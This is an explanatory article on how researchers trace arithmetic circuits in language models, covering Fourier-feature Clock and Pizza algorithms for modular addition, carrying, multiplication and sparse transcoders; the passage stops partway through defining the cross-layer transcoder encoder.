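# Arithmetic circuits in language models, traced with cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

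## Background: how a transformer reads a sum, and what a circuit is

Large language models are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Many of them can also add. Given the prompt `calc: 36+59=`, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, continues with 95. It produces the answer in one forward pass, a single run from input to output with no written steps in between, and no programmer gave it a procedure for addition. What Anthropic's researchers found does not fit well with either of the two first guesses in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), that training stored a huge table of sums or that the network learned the column method taught in schools.

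Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover such procedures from inside a trained network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Much of the recent evidence about addition in large models comes from two linked tools that Anthropic researchers described in March 2025. Cross-layer transcoders restate part of the network's computation in units a person can read, and attribution graphs show how those units combine to give one answer.

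Arithmetic suits this kind of work because a researcher can list every input. Two operands from 0 to 99 make 10,000 problems, each with a known answer. If a researcher labels a unit in a network as responding to sarcasm, the label rests on a sample of texts and may fail on others. Running all 10,000 sums shows a unit's complete behaviour on those sums, though the unit may also respond to texts that contain no sums. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, also chose small-number addition because it is among the simplest things that most language models and most adults do competently.

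### The prompt on its way through the network

A transformer, the type of network these models use, first splits its input into tokens, which can be words, word fragments, digits or punctuation marks. In the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, each operand is one token, so the sum 36+59= is split into 36, +, 59 and =. An embedding table then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with anywhere from hundreds of entries in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

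That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. If *r*ᵢ is the residual stream after layer *i*, *a*ᵢ the output of that layer's attention part and *m*ᵢ the output of its MLP part, then

*r*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ₋₁ + *a*ᵢ + *m*ᵢ, with *r*₀ the embedding.

Each layer can only add to the residual stream, so its output stays available to all later layers unless one of them adds the negative of that output.

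At the start, the vector at the = position holds nothing about 36 or 59. Attention has to bring that information over. Each attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and what a head does falls into two separable parts. It computes an attention pattern, the weights *A*ᵢⱼ that decide how much position *i* takes from each earlier position *j*. Then it moves the content. If *x*ⱼ is the residual stream at position *j*, the head adds

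Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ *W*ₒ*W*ᵥ *x*ⱼ

to position *i*, where *W*ᵥ and *W*ₒ are matrices that training has fixed. The pattern depends on the input in a nonlinear way. Once someone holds the pattern constant, though, everything else the head does is linear, and attribution graphs rely on this.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix to get a longer vector, typically four times as long, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. A common choice of nonlinear function, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The entries just after the nonlinear step are the activations of the MLP's neurons.

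After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the = position into logits, one score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. For this prompt, the token 95 has the highest probability.

The number of layers limits how many steps a model can carry out in sequence within a pass. Anthropic's research model 18L, for example, has 18 layers in which to get from two operands to an answer. (The prompt includes the prefix "calc:" because 18L does much better on the problem with it, though Claude 3.5 Haiku does not need it.) A model that writes out its working gets a new pass for every token it writes, which is a different process from the single-pass computation described here.

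### How models cut up numbers

The tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, determines whether 36 is one token or two. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) explains that GPT-3's number tokens were based on how often strings appeared in text, so 710 might have its own token while 711 has none. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a token for every string of one, two or three digits. PaLM and the first two generations of Llama split every number into single digits. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026), Qwen models also use single digits, while newer Llama models use tokens of up to three digits. For example, 347 is one token for Llama 3 8B and three tokens for Gemma 2 9B, two of the models in *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025).

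How a model tokenizes numbers changes the task. A model with a token for 95 has to work out both digits of the answer in the same pass. Gemma 2 outputs the 9 in one pass and the 5 in the next, but the 9 depends on the carry from 6+9, so the first pass must account for that carry before the model has written the 5. Researchers therefore can't assume, without further evidence, that a circuit they find in one kind of model also describes the other kind.

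Longer numbers can also be split into chunks that don't line up with the chunks of their sum. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split numbers from the left, so 8302080 + 3529456 becomes 830|208|0 + 352|945|6, and the answer 11831536 becomes 118|315|36. Singh and Strouse aligned the chunks by adding commas (8,302,080). On operands of seven to nine digits, this raised the accuracy of the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 from 75.6% to 97.8%, and that of GPT-4 from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators worked about as well. Extra spaces that lengthened the prompt without changing the splits did not help GPT-3.5, so the gain does seem to come from alignment rather than additional computation. Both models are old now, and two-digit sums avoid the problem when each operand fits in one token.

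### Modular arithmetic

Modular arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. Modulo 10, the number 95 becomes 5, because 95 is nine tens with 5 left over. The last digit of a whole number is that number mod 10.

The remainder of a sum depends only on the remainders of its parts. So (36 + 59) mod 10 = (6 + 9) mod 10 = 15 mod 10 = 5, and the tens digits don't matter. A ten-by-ten table is enough to find the last digit of the sum of any two numbers, however long. But the remainder doesn't show how large the sum is, since 15, 95 and 1,005 all equal 5 mod 10.

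The last digit also illustrates why a network needs a nonlinear step. In a transformer without MLPs, with its attention patterns and normalisation (the rescaling of vectors before each layer) held constant, each operand contributes separately to the score of every candidate answer, and the contributions add up. Let *D* be the score for "ends in 0" minus the score for "ends in 5". To give the right last digit, *D* must be positive for 0+0 and 5+5 and negative for 0+5 and 5+0. But *D* is one number from the first operand plus one number from the second, so its values for 0+0 and 5+5 have the same total as its values for 0+5 and 5+0. The first total would have to be positive and the second negative, so this network cannot get all four cases right.

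Ordinary addition does not have that problem. If every candidate answer *c* gets the score *c*(*a*+*b*) − *c*²/2, the contributions of *a* and *b* stay separate and the right answer still scores highest, though by a very small margin: for 36+59, the answer 95 scores 4512.5, while 94 and 96 each score 4512. The rough size of a sum is easy to get by adding separate contributions from the two operands, but getting the exact last digit takes something that responds to both operands together.

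### Features, superposition and circuits

The obvious way to look for that something is to examine the neurons one at a time, but even a small model has a lot of them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 239,616 MLP neurons in Gemma 2 2B.

The larger difficulty is that most neurons in a language model are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context.

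The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network can represent more properties than it has neurons by giving each property a direction in space instead of its own neuron. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to represent five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a reading of one property includes about 0.31 of its neighbour's activity. This interference causes little error if the two are rarely active together.

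These were toy networks, and the researchers who built them said it was very unclear how much carries over to real ones. Some researchers also still see neurons as a useful unit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B and found that circuits of plain neurons could be about as small as circuits of learned units, provided the neurons are measured inside the MLP, before the second matrix mixes them.

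Researchers use the word "feature" both for properties of the input and for the units that represent them, and they have not agreed on a definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* considers three: any function of the input, any property that a human can understand, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. It tentatively favours the last. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that its own notion of a feature is still fuzzy. In practice, a feature in the circuit-tracing work is a sparsely active unit, learned by a transcoder, that tends to respond to one recognisable property.

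A circuit is a small part of the network's computational graph that accounts for one behaviour. Its nodes are units such as neurons or features, and its edges are the causal influences between them. The same unit at two token positions counts as two nodes. Lindsey and colleagues give an example from outside arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with Austin, and the proposed circuit runs from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to favour Austin.

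### Testing a causal claim

A diagram like that is a hypothesis, because the Texas features might be active without affecting the answer. To test it, researchers intervene by changing an activation inside the running model and checking whether the output changes.

Ablation removes a unit's contribution by replacing its activation. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes the usual replacements. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and interchange ablation sets it to the unit's value on another input. Zero ablation is the simplest, but *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that it typically pushes the network outside the range of states it met in training, so a wrong answer may only reflect the unfamiliar state. Interchange ablation, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call activation patching in *How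 to use and interpret activation patching*, can test whether units carry a particular difference between two inputs. If a researcher records some units on 33+59, pastes their activations into a run on 36+59, and sees the answer move from 95 to 92, then those units carry whatever distinguishes 33 from 36.

Arora and colleagues score an entire circuit in a similar way. They choose a measure *m* of the behaviour, such as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one, and mean-ablate everything outside the circuit. Then

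faithfulness = (*m* with only the circuit intact − *m* with everything ablated) / (*m* of the full model − *m* with everything ablated).

Completeness is the same fraction, measured with the circuit ablated and the rest of the model left alone. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Faithfulness in this sense measures whether a set of units is enough to produce the behaviour. Mechanistic faithfulness instead concerns whether a substitute network computes by the same steps as the original.

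Steering changes a unit's activity by a chosen amount instead of removing it. Ameisen and colleagues often multiply a feature's activity by −1, which pushes the model away from the property the feature represents. Researchers can also activate features that the prompt did not. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features in their place, the model answered Sacramento. This result is stronger evidence than a failure under ablation, because the hypothesis predicted that particular wrong answer, while almost any damage can make a model fail.

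Even a successful intervention leaves some doubt. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reviews evidence that results depend on choices that papers often leave unstated, such as the replacement value and whether the researcher measures probability, logit difference or accuracy. It also cites work by Makelov and colleagues, who showed that patching can change a model's behaviour by activating a dormant pathway that the model was not using for the task.

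## Modular addition and carrying in small transformers

To compute the last digit of a sum, a network needs a part that responds to both operands together. Small networks trained only on modular addition show how training can produce such a part, and researchers can analyze them completely. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* for a one-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons.

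The network takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, and must output the sum mod 113. Every number has its own token, so nothing in the tokens indicates that 36 comes just before 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible problems. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of them, about 3,800, and tested on the rest. They used weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step.

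The network soon got every training problem right but kept failing on the test problems for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data). At around 10,000 epochs, test accuracy climbed to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had reported this kind of late generalisation in 2022 and called it grokking. According to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), others soon saw it in networks without attention, so some researchers' view that it was peculiar to transformers did not last long.

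### The Clock algorithm

The procedure that Nanda and colleagues found treats numbers as angles. For a modulus *P* and a whole-number frequency *k*, it maps the number *a* to the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*) on a circle, where *w* = 2π*k*/*P*. Adding *P* to a number rotates its point through exactly *k* full turns, back to where it started, so numbers that are equal mod *P* share the same point. Representations of this kind are called Fourier features.

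Adding two numbers now means adding two angles. The network holds coordinates rather than angles, however, so it needs the angle-addition identities from trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Each term on the right multiplies a function of *a* by a function of *b*, which a sum of separate contributions from *a* and *b* can't produce. Attention can approximate these products because the weight a head puts on one operand depends on the other, and that weight scales the content the head moves. The MLP's nonlinearity can also produce them. Nanda and colleagues located the computation in the attention and MLP layers together.

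To score a candidate answer *c*, the network uses the same trick once more:

cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) sin(*wc*)

For any given *c*, cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are constants, so this step is linear and the output weights can carry it out. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. The network does all this at several frequencies in parallel and adds the results, so the logit of *c* is approximately a weighted sum of cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) over the frequencies. Later papers call this the Clock algorithm.

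A clock face, with *P* = 12, shows why using only one frequency is a poor choice. At frequency 1, each hour is 30 degrees. For 8+9, the angles are 240 and 270 degrees, which add up to 510, or 150 after removing a full turn, and that is 5 o'clock. The answer 5 scores 1, but 4 and 6 are 30 degrees away and still score 0.87. At frequency 5, each hour is 150 degrees, and the answers that score 0.87 are 0 and 10 instead.

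| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 or 6 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 or 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 9 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 0 or 10 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 11 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With both waves combined, the correct answer, 5, scores 1 higher than the next-best answer, up from 0.13. Both waves peak at 5, but near the other numbers where one wave is almost as high, the other is usually lower.

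The problem is much worse with 113 numbers. With any single frequency, two wrong answers lie one 113th of a turn from the right one and score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. Larger weights could widen this gap, but weight decay penalizes them. The network of Nanda and colleagues uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weight on each, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

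Addition doesn't favor those five frequencies over others, because multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant mod 113 keeps all the sums correct. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, count 12,656 relabelings of the numbers that leave modular addition intact. They trained each network on two "languages" that had no number tokens in common. With addition as the only task, the two languages put their answers in closely overlapping subspaces, but the directions for the same number were unrelated (average cosine similarity 0.015). When the networks also had to pick the larger of two numbers, the similarity rose to 0.843. So a network can do modular addition perfectly without representing which numbers are big, but a language model needs to represent this to add 36 and 59.

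### Evidence from the weights, and what happens during training

A Fourier transform splits a pattern into waves and gives the strength of each. Applied to the embedding table, it gave non-negligible strength at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of those. That alone would be suggestive at best, but there is stronger evidence that the MLP and its output weights use the same five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found that ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, reproduce the matrix that takes MLP neurons to logits with an error under 0.55% of its size. Along each direction, a single multiple of cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) or sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in the MLP's activity. The Clock formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits.

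Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss (the training error measure) much worse, while removing any of the others did no harm. Keeping only the five cut the loss by 70%, so what the formula leaves out seems to be mostly noise. Deleting the ten directions from the MLP's output made the network do worse than uniform guessing.

Nanda and colleagues also used two of these ablations to track the network during training. One keeps only the five frequencies in the logits and the other removes only those five. The measurements showed that the Clock circuit grew steadily between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while test accuracy barely moved. Test accuracy jumped afterwards, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what the network had memorised. In their experiments, networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation, and with enough training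 data the delay in generalising disappeared.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes the later explanation that a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete, and that weight decay favours the one that gets good results with smaller weights. In 2023, Varma and colleagues used this explanation to predict that a network that has already generalised would go back to memorising if training continued on too little data. They then confirmed this effect, known as "ungrokking".

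The 2023 measurements require knowing the finished network's frequencies first. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) defines a measurement that doesn't, called the "Fourier fraction". It is the share of the variation in a hidden unit's activity, across all pairs (*a*, *b*), that remains after averaging the activity over pairs with the same sum. The fraction is 1 if the unit's activity depends only on the sum, whatever the frequency.

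The basic finding has held up well. Riemenschneider and Frank analysed 20 networks in each of five training conditions, and removing the selected Fourier directions cut accuracy by at least 0.961 in every one. The products in the angle-addition identities also appear in a diffusion model. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained the model to draw the class *a*+*b* from pictures of *a* and *b*, and found the separate waves for the operands in the attention output and their products in the MLP.

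### The Pizza algorithm

It is less clear whether all such networks multiply in the way the Clock requires. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two versions of a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59, one standard and one with a fixed attention pattern. With the pattern fixed, attention could only add the two embeddings, not multiply them, but the network still learned the task.

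Its embeddings also form circles. With attention fixed, though, the MLP receives the sum of two points, which amounts to their midpoint:

½(cos *wa* + cos *wb*, sin *wa* + sin *wb*) = cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) · (cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. Pairs with a nearby sum have midpoints on a slightly rotated line, so the disc divides into thin slices, hence "Pizza". Two things are still in the way. The midpoint can be on either side of the centre, and its angle is half of what the network needs. Absolute values fix both, since they discard the sign and |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. A pair of ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, as |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). The score that comes out is

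|cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)),

which is the Clock's score times a factor that depends on the difference between the operands.

For 8+9 on the clock face at frequency 1, that factor is 0.97 and has little effect. For 2+8 it is zero, because the two numbers are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 3 and 9 is also the centre, so later processing at that frequency cannot distinguish the two sums, although 2+8 is 10 and 3+9 is 0 (mod 12). With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. This is a reason specific to the Pizza algorithm for using several frequencies, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

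Zhong and colleagues used several tests to tell the algorithms apart. If a network uses the operands' embeddings only through their sum, a small change to either embedding has the same effect on a logit. In the Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the value of the other. Their gradient symmetricity measures how similar the two effects are, with 1 meaning identical, and was 0.99 for the network with fixed attention and 0.33 for the standard one. Distance irrelevance is the variation in the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same *a*−*b*, divided by its variation over all pairs. A low value means that *a*−*b* largely determines the logit. Distance irrelevance was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the standard one.

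The test I'd call hardest to explain away is not a score but a prediction about errors.

Zhong and colleagues removed everything from the embeddings except one circle. The network with fixed attention kept 32.8% accuracy, and it failed completely at particular values of *a*−*b*, as the Pizza formula implies. With three circles it reached 91.4%, and the standard network reached 100%. The Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in the logits that the fixed-attention network produced from one circle, against about 75% for the Clock formula.

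They also blended fixed and ordinary attention in different proportions and found a fairly sharp boundary between the two algorithms. A larger share of ordinary attention favoured the Clock, and wider networks needed a larger share before they switched to it. These results cover only the networks whose embeddings formed circles, and 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained met that criterion. The paper therefore doesn't show that a network must learn one of the two algorithms.

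### One algorithm or two?

Since 2025 several papers have argued that the difference is smaller than it looks. The argument starts from what a single neuron receives. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that nearly all first-layer neurons, in plain MLPs and in both of Zhong's transformers, have an input close to

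cos(*wa* + φ₁) + cos(*wb* + φ₂),

where φ₁ and φ₂ are shifts that differ between neurons. They call these simple neurons.

The neuron's input is cos *u* + cos *v*, where *u* = *wa* + φ₁ and *v* = *wb* + φ₂. This sum equals 2 cos((*u*−*v*)/2) cos((*u*+*v*)/2), and after the ReLU the neuron's output contains a term proportional to |cos((*u*−*v*)/2)| · cos(*u*+*v*). Adding two waves and applying a ReLU therefore produces a wave in *a*+*b*. If each neuron's weight to candidate *c* is cos(*wc* + φ₁ + φ₂), averaging over many neurons with different shifts cancels the other terms and leaves a multiple of cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) times the average of |cos((*u*−*v*)/2)|.

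That last factor determines whether the network computes the Pizza's score or the Clock's. If φ₁ = φ₂ in every neuron, *u*−*v* equals *w*(*a*−*b*) and the result is the Pizza's score. If the two shifts are independent, the factor averages out to a constant that doesn't depend on *a*−*b*, and the result is the Clock's score, even though attention performs no multiplication. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network with independent random shifts gives the right answer with probability tending to 1 as the number of neurons grows.

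In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) use these shifts to argue that the Clock and Pizza networks do not learn two different algorithms. When the shifts are equal, the inputs to neurons that share a frequency lie on a two-dimensional disc, whereas independent shifts spread them over a torus in four dimensions. The researchers downloaded the network that Zhong and colleagues had used as their example of a Clock and found that, at the frequency they examined, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in the first-layer inputs, as in the Pizza network. Only an MLP that received the two embeddings concatenated rather than added produced the torus. They conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, does not occur naturally.

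Their results don't fully support that conclusion. In their appendix, gradient symmetricity still differs strongly between transformers with ordinary and fixed attention, though neither of the 2023 tests classifies every network correctly. They also report that some neurons in the standard transformers carry an extra wave in the combined operands, which they attribute to attention acting as a weak nonlinear step. The two kinds of transformer seem to share most of their first-layer geometry but differ in how much multiplication attention performs. Whether they count as using one algorithm or two depends on how finely one distinguishes algorithms.

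A high distance irrelevance therefore isn't enough to show that attention multiplies. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), which compares learning rules on addition mod 31, found values from 0.976 to 0.990 in every network. This is strong evidence against the Pizza algorithm, but independent shifts would produce the same values. The paper also warns against relying on explained variance, because the Clock's basis explains 81% of the variance in artificial Pizza data, and the reverse holds too.

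McCracken and colleagues propose a more abstract unification based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, if a modulus is a product of numbers, no two of which share a factor greater than 1, the remainders for those numbers determine the answer. For 8+9 mod 12, the sum leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4, and 5 is the only number from 0 to 11 with both remainders. Certain frequencies compute these remainders. On a clock face, frequency 4 moves each hour by 120 degrees, so numbers that differ by 3 land on the same point, and a number's position depends only on its remainder mod 3.

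Because 59 and 113 are prime, no frequency divides the numbers modulo either one into exact groups like this. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie near each other on a given frequency's circle. For example, 0, 5 and 10 are neighbours on the clock face at frequency 5. A neuron fires for one approximate coset, neurons at other frequencies fire for others, and the correct answer is the number these cosets share.

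Under this account, a number of random frequencies proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the modulus, should be enough to separate the right answer from the others by a decent margin. For *n* = 113, the formula gives six frequencies for a 90% chance that the right answer's score exceeds every other answer's by at least a tenth of the right answer's score. In trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow logarithmically with the modulus, for both prime and composite moduli. With modulus 66, which is composite, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact groups.

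This is good evidence about how frequencies combine, but the template fits both the Clock and the Pizza, so it can't show how a particular network gets its wave in *a*+*b*. McCracken and colleagues also report that an MLP with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learns roughly *n*/2 frequencies. Adding an embedding or another layer reduces that to a handful, and they don't know why. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers a "lottery ticket" account of a related question, why each neuron ends up with a single frequency, in which the random starting weights favour one frequency over the rest.

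### Carrying

These networks don't have to carry, because the answer to a modular sum is a single token. In ordinary addition with one token per digit, each digit of the answer can also depend on the columns to its right. If the two digits in a column add up to 10 or more, the column always produces a carry. If they add up to 8 or less, it never does. If they add up to exactly 9, it produces a carry only when it receives one from the column to its right.

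A column whose digits sum to nine passes on any carry it receives, so changing the last digit of one number can change the first digit of the answer. For example, 4444+5555 is 9999, but 4444+5556 is 10000. A model that writes its answer from left to right may therefore need the carries from every column before it can write the first digit.

Quirke and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer on multi-digit addition and analysed it. The model split the problem into parallel streams, one for each digit of the answer, instead of working through the columns in order. Separate parts of the model added a column's digits and detected carries. Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025), in *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, summarise the finding as attention heads with functions that mirror human-designed arithmetic algorithms. The model did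 badly when a carry had to run through several columns whose digits added up to 9. Random training data contains few such problems. The chance that the units column produces a carry and the next two columns both add up to 9 is 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about one in 220.

The attention heads in this circuit pick out individual digits by position, so the circuit can't work unchanged in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where each operand is one token.

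### Multiplication

For harder operations, the main question is whether training finds a procedure at all. Africa and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to compute *a* to the power *b* modulo *c*. It reached 13% test accuracy when they drew *a* and *b* evenly from the numbers up to a million, and 80% when they favoured small numbers. Accuracy also rose in steps. Between epochs 1,725 and 1,750, accuracy for the moduli 23, 46, 69 and 92 rose together from about 20% to 100%. These are all the multiples of 23 in the range, which suggests that the network had learned something they share. The researchers found no clear sign of this shared structure in the embeddings.

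Long multiplication is harder for a network than addition because a digit of the answer can depend on many pairs of digits. In the product of two four-digit numbers, the thousands digit depends on four products of single digits, plus carries from six more. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of training a small transformer on such problems. With ordinary training on questions and answers, it got fewer than 1% right. With implicit chain of thought, which starts with the intermediate steps written out and gradually removes them from the training data, the same architecture got 100% right without writing out any steps.

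Bai and colleagues examined the successful network to see what the other one lacked. It represented digits with Fourier features, and its attention heads formed products of digit pairs at earlier positions and retrieved them later to compute digits of the answer. The network with ordinary training had learned a solution without these long-range connections. To test whether this explained its failure, they again trained without intermediate steps, but added a second objective of predicting the running sum of the products at each digit. Accuracy rose to 99%, which showed that the architecture was capable of multiplication but ordinary training had failed to find the procedure.

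## Cross-layer transcoders: restating the MLPs in sparse features

The networks trained on modular addition performed only that task, so researchers could look for each neuron's part in it. Most neurons in a language model are polysemantic, so to trace a circuit there, researchers first restate the MLPs in units that each have fewer meanings.

The usual tool for finding such units is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a vector from inside the model, such as an MLP's output, into a much longer vector whose entries are mostly zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector from the nonzero entries, which researchers treat as the features present in that vector.

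This describes a state of the model, but a circuit also needs the steps between states. Suppose one SAE finds features for "6" and "9" just before an MLP, and another finds a feature for "the sum ends in 5" just after it. Neither SAE shows how the MLP computed the third feature from the first two, because the computation runs through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Researchers can measure one feature's effect on another for a given prompt, but the result may not hold for other prompts. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a Polish-surname feature that activates a later feature. A test on one prompt doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish feature sometimes fires without activating it.

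### Transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues instead trained a sparse network to predict an MLP's output from its input. Two other groups had already proposed this idea, but Dunefsky and colleagues were the first to explore it in detail and use it to find circuits. Their transcoder computes

*f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

*T*(*x*) = *Df* + *b*′

where *x* is the MLP's input and *f* lists the activity of every feature. Each feature has an encoder vector, a row of *E*, which determines what activates it. It also has a decoder vector, a column of *D*, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activity. Training minimises

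‖MLP(*x*) − *T*(*x*)‖² + λ Σₙ *f*ₙ.

The first term is the error in the predicted output. The second penalizes the total activity of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

The equations for an SAE are the same except for the target, but a transcoder can take the MLP's place. Once transcoders have replaced the MLPs, a feature *s* can affect a later feature *t* at the same position directly, by adding to the residual stream that *t* reads. Leaving normalisation aside, its direct contribution to the input of *t* is

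*f*ₛ × (*d*ₛ · *e*ₜ),

the activity of *s* times the dot product of its decoder vector with the encoder vector of *t*. The dot product is a virtual weight, and it is the same for every prompt. If it is 0.5, then *s* contributes 1.5 when its activity is 3 and 0.5 when its activity is 1.

One of the first tests involved numbers. GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, tends to continue "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with two digits above 37. Dunefsky and colleagues used a transcoder to replace one late MLP that earlier work had shown to matter for this, and tested all 100 possible starting years. The three features whose activity varied most responded to years in certain ranges and raised the scores of later years. A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, and matching that took many more neurons. However, the full transcoder did worse than the original MLP, and one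 feature that raised all years about equally caused a sharp drop in performance.

It is less certain that transcoders are as accurate as SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues found them at least as good on three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but they tuned the learning rate only on transcoders. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) got a less favourable result on Pythia 160M, a small open model. With 32 features active, inserting a transcoder raised the model's loss by 1.23%, compared with 1.10% for an SAE. A transcoder's task is harder, though, because it has to compute the output that an SAE receives as its input.

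Paulo and colleagues' remedy was the skip transcoder, which adds a direct linear path from input to output:

*T*(*x*) = *D* TopK(*Ex* + *b*) + *Sx* + *b*′

TopK keeps the *k* largest entries and sets the rest to zero. With so few features active, a plain transcoder can respond to only a few directions in its input at a time, whereas an MLP responds to many. The matrix *S* can compute the linear part of the MLP's function. On Pythia 160M, adding *S* reduced the loss increase to 0.73%, and on Gemma 2 2B the increase was 0.53%, compared with 1.60% for an SAE. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) adopted skip transcoders partly for this reason.

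Transcoder features were also easier to describe. Paulo and colleagues had a language model write a description of each feature and then use that description to pick out the texts that activate the feature. On Pythia 160M, accuracy was 70.2% for SAE features, 78.7% for plain transcoders and 80.9% for skip transcoders. Scores like these are limited evidence about circuits. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the network need not use a feature that is easy to describe. They cite work in which SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several such tests, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values. The skip path also has a drawback, because whatever passes through *S* belongs to no feature. Paulo and colleagues expected skip transcoders to be better for circuits but did not test this.

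### The cross-layer transcoder, step by step

For Claude 3.5 Haiku and 18L, Ameisen and colleagues changed which layers a feature can write to. Their cross-layer transcoder (CLT) covers all of a model's MLPs at once. A feature that reads the residual stream at layer 5 can contribute to the MLP output of layer 5 and every later layer.

The encoder comes first. If *x*ᵢ is the residual stream at layer *i*, the activities of that layer's features are

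*f*ᵢ = JumpReLU(*E*ᵢ*x*ᵢ).

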